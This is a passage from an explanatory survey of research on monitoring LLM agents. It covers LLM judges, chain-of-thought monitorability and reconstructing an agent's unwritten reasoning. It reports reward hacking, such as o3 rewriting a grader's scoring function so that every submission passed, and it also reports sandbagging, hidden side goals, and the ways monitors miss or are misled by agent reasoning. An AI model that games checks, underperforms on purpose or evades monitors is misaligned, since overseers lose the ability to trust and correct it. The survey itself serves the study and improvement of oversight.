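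The comparison isn't quite even, since the classifiers were trained on labelled failures and the judges were not. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current models. The classifiers partly learned the vocabulary of one domain, and their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to around 0.8. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can also depend on the trajectories it evaluates, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another.

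### The judge's instructions

A judge can detect a problem without the monitoring system acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the system's automatic quality gate flagged none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the built-in judge had written notes about a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart under brand voice. The gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks, not to these scores, so even the correct notes had no effect, though some may have been false alarms.

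*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) specifies more carefully what the judge should look for. Its Universal Verifier, a system for judging web agents, first has a model write a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run, so that the criteria aren't biased towards what the agent did. The system then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. For the used-car search, one criterion would be that the car is from 2022, and the relevant screenshot would show 2021. The system also scores process and outcome separately, so an agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

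The Universal Verifier accepted between 1% and 8% of the runs that human labellers had marked as failures. Two earlier judges accepted more: WebJudge at least 22% and WebVoyager at least 45%. The Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2 and the earlier judges on o4-mini and GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap. But Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria produced about half of the verifier's gains in agreement with humans during development.

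### Naming the faulty step

An operator who wants to repair an agent also needs to know where the run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the last step, without reading the run, correctly located the error in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in three groups of customer-service runs. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse in all three groups.

This result comes from how the failures were labeled. The researchers replayed each failed run on a fresh copy of the database and looked for the first action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In the rest, the agent had stopped, and the researchers' convention was to label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When the replay could confirm a decisive action, always naming the last step was hardly better than chance. The judges often named a cause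 earlier than the labeled step, which could be a reasonable reading. When the researchers explained the convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another. A high score for locating errors therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores the content, such as always naming the last step.

### Long runs

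A longer log contains more evidence but also more irrelevant material. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used simulated runs in which an agent pays a user's debts, and padded them to different lengths with email and file searches. Each run had a version with a violation, such as spending money from the wrong budget, and a version without it. Monitors rated how suspicious each version was from 1 to 5. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both versions almost the same average rating, and some monitors rated the harmless version as more suspicious.

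The team then split the work between two models. One extracted the relevant facts from the log, and the other judged only that list. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, although the weakest model gained little. However, the extracting model had separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the original monitor was only told to look for concerning behaviour in general. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the more specific instructions.

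A similar pattern appears when a monitor has to approve actions before the agent carries them out. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, gave six judges matched faulty and clean action sequences and varied how many actions the judges reviewed at once. They scored each judge by the share of faulty sequences it rejected minus the share of clean ones it rejected, the same idea as paired discrimination. All six scored highest when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. When they reviewed more, they mostly rejected more sequences, both faulty and clean.

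Monitors that see only a short window can miss errors that show up across several turns. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a monitor has to know what was already in the cart. Models also differ in how well they handle long runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short runs were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-run results did not predict the drop.

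### Questions and debates

Besides reading an agent's run, monitors can use debate, in which models argue over whether the run contains misconduct and a judge decides. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared debate and interrogation across five monitor models and two types of task, and found that no method was best everywhere. GPT-5 did well enough by reading the run directly. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate without access to the run. This "blind" debate also had the highest average across all the models. On some tasks, the agent's reasoning had misled judges that could read it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved less with every method.

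In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a monitor question the agent while it worked. Some agents had a second goal that the user had not asked for. They achieved it in 46.0% of runs when they only expected oversight, and in 20.7% when the monitor frequently asked about their specific actions. Generic questions did not have the same effect. The monitor's questions also helped later reviewers tell which agents had the extra goal, but the agents' answers gave no consistent further benefit. Answers may be even less useful when the agent is honestly mistaken, since an agent that wrongly treats a test drive as booked will probably confirm the booking if asked.

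## How much does the agent's written reasoning reveal?

An agent writes its chain of thought before it acts and may use it to choose the action, whereas its answers to a monitor's questions explain the action afterward. But the chain of thought helps a monitor only if it reflects what determined the action and the monitor reads it correctly.

### Why models write down their reasons

Models have to work through long calculations in text, as described earlier, so on a hard enough task the chain of thought contains information that the model is actually using. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this the *necessity* to think out loud. Models also have a *propensity* to think out loud, which means they often write down their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

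Whether a choice requires written steps matters when something is missing from the text. An agent probably has to write out steps to compare forty cars on price, mileage and warranty, so the comparison should appear in the text. The agent can pick the first car on the list without writing any steps, so it may or may not write a reason.

The way developers train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also makes the chain of thought informative. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly push the chain of thought to look good. The chain of thought can then include things that training discourages in the answer. The joint paper gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website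 instructed me to".

Written reasoning can be wrong even when the model needs it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, correct answers often came with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. A monitor may therefore find a faulty derivation alongside a correct answer and be unable to tell whether the model relied on the faulty part.

### Hints that go unmentioned

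Experiments with hints show that written reasoning can mislead. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions with a bias in the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their explanations systematically left out the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention it.

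These experiments measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability requires less, because a chain of thought that omits half of an agent's reasons can still contain the sentence "I'll skip the eligibility check", which is enough for a monitor to flag. The tests also mostly use short questions, and following a hint takes little reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still have to write down the steps of a complicated plan.

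The joint paper concluded in 2025 that monitoring the chain of thought is useful but fragile. Developers could damage it by rewarding reasoning for being short or looking acceptable. Much longer reinforcement learning might move the text away from readable language, and new architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations. The paper also warns against treating harmless-looking text as strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need the text for the task.

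### How much transcript readers catch

OpenAI's monitorability tests score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of sound cases it correctly passes. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flags everything scores 0. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on these tests, found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor and leading models at the time were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

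A more recent test used MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts from software and machine-learning tasks. Human reviewers labelled part of the collection for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's monitoring tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught nearly all *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a high score on a task. They caught around 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a potentially dangerous skill.

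In one reward-hacking case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a programming contest. It found that its code shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. It wrote in its chain of thought that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". All the monitors that Hall and Thompson tested on the case flagged it. The edit was also visible in the agent's actions, so the detection rates don't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

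The sandbagging cases are more artificial. METR typically made them by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. This removes an obvious giveaway, but the agent was still following an order, and an agent that underperformed for its own reasons might write something quite different. An agent that fails by honest mistake has no plan to mention.

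Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 80 of them, but it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other runs. Only about one flag in seven is correct, and the monitor misses 20 sandbagging runs.

The same monitor can still help to estimate how common the problem is. If *f* is the share of all runs that it flags, then

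share of faulty runs = (*f* − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Here, *f* is 575/10,000, so the estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct. Hall and Thompson similarly consider the monitors unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught, but very useful for estimating average rates. However, such estimates need an accurate false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate in this example were actually 6% and the operator assumed 5%, the estimate would be 2.3%, more than twice the real share.

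### When more text makes a monitor worse

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can come to agree with it. After the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had used to analyse transcripts, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". In the "blind" debates described earlier, some judges did better without access to the run, which suggests the same problem.

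Researchers have also measured the effect by varying which parts of a run the monitor receives. They gave agents a harmful side task along with ordinary work in personal assistance, software engineering or machine learning. Some monitors received only the actions, some only the written reasoning, and some both. In a fourth setup, one model read everything and picked out suspicious excerpts, and a second model received only those excerpts and a description of the agent's ordinary task, then judged the excerpts.

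Across eight combinations of monitor model and test setting, monitors did best with the excerpts in seven and with the full reasoning and actions in one. Actions alone never gave the best results and gave the worst in five, so the written reasoning contained useful evidence. But agents often discussed the side task openly, as if it were part of the job, and monitors then assumed the user had asked for it, even though they had the user's instructions. Monitors that saw only a task description and a few excerpts could notice the mismatch more easily.

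In the personal-assistance setting, the model that selected excerpts sometimes accepted the side task as harmless and so failed to pass on the most suspicious passages. Selecting excerpts helped the weaker monitor more than the stronger one, and the runs were no longer than about 40,000 tokens. A stronger monitor may need less filtering on runs of that length, though many operators will choose a cheap monitor for much longer ones.

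### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could detect faults behind a correct answer, which a judge that checks only the outcome can't do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how often monitors catch such faults. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. These were written solutions to single questions, not agent runs, and the researchers inserted no errors.

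Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight monitors read the solutions and scored each monitor by *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. When they weren't given the correct answer, the monitors averaged 0.64. Claude Fable 5 reached 0.84, while three of the weaker monitors scored below 0.55. On average, the monitors caught about 52% of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step. They also flagged about a third of the sound solutions, so they were only modestly better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

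Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy to 0.80, but nearly all the improvement in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers, recall fell to about 44%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The monitors had been warned in their instructions that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

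A program that ignored the reasoning and only compared answers would have scored even higher. Of the 107 solutions with errors, it would have caught the 83 with wrong answers, and it would have raised no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of (0.78 + 1)/2 = 0.89. But it would have missed the other 24, which only a reader of the reasoning could catch. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has checked the argument.

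Yeadon and colleagues tested how much the supplied answer influenced the verdicts by keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer that seven of the monitors received as "known correct". When they supplied the solution's own wrong answer, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer faulty solutions than with the true answer, and 39 points fewer than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had named the exact faulty step. With the false answer, the monitors passed 98 of those. Strong monitors were also affected, with Claude Fable 5 going from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

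Conversely, when a wrong answer was labelled as correct, the monitors flagged many more sound solutions. In 83% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the argument that the annotators had found to be sound. This matters even when nobody plants a false answer, because official answers can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

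The result for right answers with faulty reasoning is less certain, because it rests on 24 solutions and most of their errors were minor. In eight solutions, the error was in an exploration or a step that the model later repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't change the answer. The main argument failed in only two. In one of those, part of the question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. The model would have been wrong if the frequency and the amplitude had moved in opposite directions.

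### Reasoning that no longer needs text

Reading the chain of thought is useful partly because models can't do some tasks without it, but that is changing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The other is *controllability*, or how well it can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. If a model gets better at solving problems without written reasoning, less of its reasoning has to appear in text. Greater controllability makes it easier for the text to differ from what the model would otherwise have written.

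They found that models reason better without text when the base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning that it predicts ordinary text better. This trend is hard to avoid because lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training a language model. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

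draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* transformer. Such a model runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. That gives it more consecutive steps of computation without any text, which weakens the architectural argument for why hard reasoning must be written down.

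*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes pre-release tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. The researchers measured difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

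These times describe the difficulty of mathematics problems, not the length of agent tasks. An agent on a long job still has to read web pages, call tools and react to the results, which leaves a log however much reasoning happens inside the model. But many of the decisions between those actions, such as the choice between two cars, would take a person much less than 40 minutes, and models may increasingly make them without writing down the reasons. This could happen even when a model isn't trying to hide anything, so it is especially relevant to honest mistakes.

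Models' control over their written reasoning has also increased from a low level. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests in which models had to follow rules about their own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. The Decoder reported success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for the most controllable of more than 13 models. AISI later found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words of reasoning.

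Those tests measure what models can do when someone instructs them, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. A model that can keep a reason out of its text might still usually write it down. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI also measured monitorability itself. The model's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone don't explain the difference.

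Taylor and colleagues conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Action logs may not fully make up for the loss, because recent models also got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied training that rewards answers based on an automatic check. Monitorability sometimes improved early in this training, but the result depended strongly on how varied the training data were.

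### Training for monitorability

Developers might also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict, a method that needs no monitor and no labels. Earlier attempts to reward a model whenever a monitor correctly judges its reasoning brought limited and inconsistent gains. That approach also ties the training to one monitor and to errors that somebody has already labelled.

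For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method then calculates how probable each output is after its own chain of thought and after each of the others. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward is

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all the sampled reasoning).

Suppose the used-car agent makes four attempts, and one ends with a click on the first car. This click has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the click had a probability of 0.8 after all four texts, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning would not make the click easier to predict than it is from the prompt alone. The average of this reward over many samples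 is called *mutual information*.

The method concentrates training on the less informative chains of thought, so that average informativeness can't rise just because the good ones get better. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings that predict its output but don't inform a human reader.

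Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

| Model | Problem | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | Training for shorter reasoning had removed useful steps | Monitorability score from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | Programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, with little sign of this in the reasoning | Monitor's recall on such programs | 1.4% | 37.4% |
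| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | The model denied known product defects | Monitor's recall on such denials | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The score in the first row comes from an LLM judge that rated two qualities proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The model scored 3.79 before its reasoning was shortened, so the method recovered 56% of a fairly small loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

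In the programming test, the false-positive rate stayed low, rising from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning can't explain the gain, because when Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded the model for writing more, its reasoning reached about the same length but the monitor's recall was only 3.9%. Across their experiments, removing passages where a model had copied its final answer into its reasoning made little difference to monitorability.

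Part of the benefit came from the models behaving better. The share of programs that passed only the visible tests fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of runs in which the customer-support model denied a defect fell from 56% to 25%. Recall in the table covers only the remaining faults. The programming monitor still missed more than 60% of those, so monitoring was not fully restored in that case.

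The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor had to predict from partial reasoning whether a small DeepSeek model would give an unsafe answer. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and a probe on the activations improved too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes other ways to train models to be easier to monitor. Some of its prompts address the problem from the hint experiments by giving the model a user's tentative diagnosis and asking it to state whether that suggestion influenced its judgement.

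The results in the table show that monitorability lost during training can be recovered, but the models tested are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether a model that can solve a problem without text would still learn to write an informative account of it, or whether the benefit would disappear with further training. They also haven't tried the method on agents that take many steps. That would take much more compute, because the method would have to sample and score alternative continuations of long runs.

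## Can an outside observer reconstruct reasoning the agent never wrote down?

Training a model to write more informative reasoning doesn't help if the model writes none down. Many agents answer at once, because long written reasoning is slow and expensive, so their logs contain only a prompt and an action. A developer could ask such an agent to explain itself as it works, but this changes the prompt and may change the action. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposed leaving the agent unchanged and having a second copy of the model write the missing reasoning afterwards.

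This copy, called a *surrogate agent*, runs the same model with the same settings and is asked to write reasoning that would lead from the agent's prompt to the agent's answer. A saved log isn't enough for this, because the operator has to be able to run the same model again and, for the check described below, obtain its token probabilities. Watson therefore can't be used in cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, where outside investigators couldn't query the main model.

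### Two ways to write the missing reasoning

A language model normally writes from left to right, which makes it hard to produce a passage that must lead to a fixed ending. Some models are also trained to *fill in the middle*. Developers cut training documents into three parts, mark each part, and move the middle to the end, so that the model learns to write a middle that fits both sides. Watson gives the surrogate a beginning and an ending, and the surrogate writes the reasoning between them. The beginning is the agent's prompt with an added instruction to think step by step, and the ending is the agent's answer, introduced by "Therefore, I think the answer is".

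Many models can't do this, so Watson has a second method, *repetitive chain of thought*. Watson gives the surrogate the prompt without the agent's answer and instructs it to reason step by step. The surrogate makes many attempts, and Watson keeps only those whose final answer another language model judges to match the agent's.

A surrogate that fills in the reasoning between a question and the agent's answer can argue towards that answer because it has already seen it. Having the surrogate attempt the question repeatedly, and keeping only the attempts that match the agent's answer, avoids this problem but introduces a different bias. Suppose an agent got a question wrong because it answered without working it out, and 18 of 20 step-by-step attempts reach the right answer. Watson would discard those 18 and keep the two that went wrong, even though their mistakes may be unrelated to the agent's.

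### Checking a reconstruction by deleting text

Watson then checks whether each reconstruction relies on the parts of the prompt that affected the agent's answer. To find those parts, it uses a method from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*. The method hides one part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. PromptExp does this for single tokens and adds up the scores, while Watson hides whole sentences, lines or blocks of code. The importance of a part is the average, over the tokens of the answer, of

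log(probability with the full prompt) − log(probability without that part).

For example, the used-car agent might find two 2022 Model 3s at the same price and reply "B" without giving a reason:

| Hidden part of the prompt | Probability of "B" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| The user's budget | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| The mileage of car B | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| The label "featured" on car B | 0.40 | 0.69 |

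The surrogate writes two accounts. One is that both cars fit the budget and B has low mileage, and the other is that both cars fit and B is the featured one. An LLM judge receives the ten most and ten least important parts of the prompt and decides whether each account emphasises the right ones. It should reject the mileage account and keep the other. In the tests, Watson continued until at least ten accounts had passed, and another model then summarised what they had in common.

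The check can expose an account that leaves out what mattered, but it can't show how the agent used the label. The agent may have taken "featured" as a sign of quality, or it may have followed the most prominent words on the page. An account giving either explanation would pass, because both emphasise the same label.

The scores are also imperfect. Dong and colleagues tested them on GPT-3.5 by replacing words in questions about whether a sentence was positive or negative. Replacing the words scored as most important changed the model's answer in 63% of cases, compared with 9% for the words scored as least important. In another test, they added "Give a short answer" to prompts and found that the instruction's importance score did not predict how much shorter the answers became (the correlation was −0.06).

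They suggest that the poor results came from OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When hiding a word pushed the original token out of the top 20, they set its log-probability to zero. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so the formula, taken literally, treats a token that has become very unlikely as certain. Comparing the meaning of the two answers worked better overall. Watson still uses the change in probabilities, and most of its tests ran on versions of GPT-3.5.

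More generally, when an observer changes a prompt to see what matters, some of the measured importance may come from the prompt being changed at all rather than from the specific change. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even changes unrelated to a decision, such as adding "Please answer this question", can affect a model's performance.

### Whether the reconstructions helped

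Rombaut and colleagues tested Watson on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on AutoCodeRover, a coding agent that must find faulty code before repairing it. A language model turned the reconstructed reasoning into a hint, and the agent tried again with it. An earlier version of the paper reported that MMLU accuracy rose from 67.02% to 74.60%, and that AutoCodeRover correctly located 73 of 103 faults, up from 65. It gave the relative gain on MMLU as 13.45%, but a rise of 7.58 points from 67.02% is a relative gain of 11.3%.

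These gains don't measure Watson's ability to detect errors, because only answers already known to be wrong from the answer key received a hint. The procedure also couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so almost any change would have raised the score. With four options per question, random guesses on the 32.98% of questions that the agent had missed would add about 8.2 points on average, slightly more than the hints did. Random guessing isn't the ideal comparison, since a model that tries again may well repeat its mistake, but the earlier version had no control that used hints without the reconstruction. The hints also came from a different model, which may have contributed its own knowledge of the subject.

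The version that Rombaut and colleagues published at a software-engineering conference in 2025 added this control and a second coding agent, OpenHands. GPT-4o-mini wrote two hints for each task. For one it saw only the task and the agent's answer, and for the other it also read the reconstructed reasoning. The MMLU figures below are averages over three runs of 374 questions each:

| Test | Hint without the reconstruction | Hint with the reconstruction |
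|---|---|---|
| MMLU, filling in the middle | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| MMLU, repetitive chain of thought | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| AutoCodeRover, faults located | 71 of 103 | 75 of 103 |
| OpenHands, faults located | 33 of 57 | 34 of 57 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with each method, one of the three MMLU runs did slightly worse with the reconstruction. The reconstruction could still help by a few points, because tests of this size would usually miss such a small benefit. But most of the hints' effect evidently didn't depend on the reconstructed reasoning.

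Rombaut and colleagues also had a developer use the reconstructions to diagnose two of AutoCodeRover's failures in Django, a web framework. In one, the agent had to find why the software treated two different database fields as equal. The reconstructions repeatedly referred to a test file, so the developer added a hint that the fault was not in any test file, and the agent then found the right place. In the other, the bug report named the method that needed fixing, but none of the reconstructions mentioned it. The developer added a hint to look at that method, which was enough to resolve the failure.

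In both cases, the developer already knew that the agent had failed. The test file appeared in the agent's proposed fix and the method was in the bug report, so a careful reader could have written the same hints without Watson. The reconstructions may have made the problems quicker to spot, but two cases without a comparison aren't enough to establish that.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

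One published reconstruction concerns a law question about a merchant's firm offer, which is a written promise to keep an offer open. The agent wrongly chose the option that such an offer is valid for three months. According to the reconstruction, this option names a characteristic of the offer and the other three don't seem relevant. Someone could write much the same in favour of any option, so the text gives a developer little idea of why the agent preferred this one.

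Rombaut and colleagues say they aim to recover the steps that "could have led to" an answer. They argue that the deletion check prevents arbitrary accounts, and they recommend reading the result as a representative sample of possible reasoning rather than a complete record. They acknowledge that the surrogate may not mirror the agent and that the judge may keep the wrong accounts.

To test the reconstructions, they used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning. They ran it both ways on 374 MMLU questions and had Watson reconstruct the reasoning for the runs where the model wrote none. The model gave the same answer in both runs for 307 questions. For 212 of these (69%), an LLM judge considered the reconstruction equivalent to the reasoning the model had written in the other run.

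Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the remaining 31% might even count in Watson's favour, since a model's written reasoning isn't always faithful and Watson checks its accounts against the prompt. That is possible, but the comparison is a weak test if both agreement and disagreement can support the method. The model's written reasoning also came from a different run, in which it worked through the question before answering, so it can't show what happened when the model answered immediately. And two sound arguments for the same exam answer will often be similar, however the model reached that answer.

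A better test would use cases where researchers know the cause because they created it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes close. Researchers used steering to push a model towards a wrong answer, then read the reasoning it wrote. Sometimes the model invented facts that supported the wrong answer. Sometimes it gave true premises that didn't lead to that answer, and a considerable share of the reasoning had both faults. A surrogate that fills in the middle is in a similar position, since it has to produce reasoning for an answer that something else has fixed. Nobody in these studies has run Watson on such cases to see how often its check would reject the invented reasons.

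*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a well-known 1977 paper in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed that healthy people, too, often give sincere explanations of their choices that don't match how they made them. As *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues, a plausible rationale can still suggest useful hypotheses, provided nobody treats it as having identified the source of a decision. A hypothesis may be enough for a developer with a failed run, because the next step is to try a fix, but an auditor who has to decide why an agent rejected a loan application needs to know what actually led to the decision.

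### Explainers attached to a running agent

Some systems use a language model to explain an agent's actions to an operator in plain language while the agent is working. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested whether such explanations would reveal that something was wrong. Their agent estimated electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. Because it was a statistical controller, not a language model, the researchers could read its beliefs directly. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's previous and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

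In the first test, the researchers added a 600-megawatt error to ten consecutive demand readings. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, contained any doubt about the readings or a recommendation to check them. At the end of the period, GPT-4o described the agent's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

It is less clear that a good explainer should have noticed the false readings. The agent's ordinary forecast error was about 403 megawatts, so the readings were only moderately unusual. Each model received one step at a time, with no second source of demand data and a prompt to focus on practical implications rather than the maths. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error in the readings and didn't run a simple statistical detector on them, so we can't tell whether the models were weak or the error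 was too small to detect.

The second test used 20 wrong actions for each model. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had rated an action in the other direction more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The models cited correct figures but presented the mistakes as, for example, caution about costs or an effort to smooth out demand.

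Here too, the instructions explain part of the result. The prompt presented the action as the agent's deliberate choice and asked why the agent had made it. Raval and colleagues did not try neutrally asking whether the action fitted the data, and they have no record of how they selected the 20 cases. The models are also old. Still, a surrogate in Watson has a similar task: connecting a given prompt to a given answer. An operator who wants to know whether an action was right should ask that separately, preferably using a model that hasn't just argued for the action.

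Another option is to let ordinary software decide the cause and use the language model only to describe it. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested this on 260 simulated incidents in machine telemetry. Conventional detectors identified the cause in 90% of them, while four language models given the same evidence identified it in 47% to 59%. When the models were asked to put the detectors' diagnosis into words, they never contradicted it in 1,300 explanations. This approach works if someone can write detectors for the possible causes, which is much easier for a faulty sensor than for an agent's choice between two cars.

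### Tracing an action without writing a reason

Later work on agents still measures influence but no longer reconstructs the reasoning. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) replays an agent's history to the model one message or tool result at a time and measures how much each addition raises the probability of the agent's eventual action. It then scores each sentence in the parts with the largest increases by how much the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed and how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

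In one case, an agent giving financial advice had instructions to be extremely frugal, yet it recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user had described earning $800 with an expensive laptop. A developer can now test whether the agent still recommends the chair without that message. In 94% of the parts examined across eight runs, all five human annotators had also picked the method's top-ranked sentence. However, eight hand-made runs is a very small test, and the annotators were judging only which sentences looked influential.

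Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, provide a larger set of 1,349 runs in which language models, under a validation procedure, had labelled the main cause of an action or refusal. Deleting one part of the run at a time ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs, while replaying the history did so in 36.9%. Always naming the part just before the action would have been right in 37.9%, so replaying was no better than this simple rule at picking a single cause.

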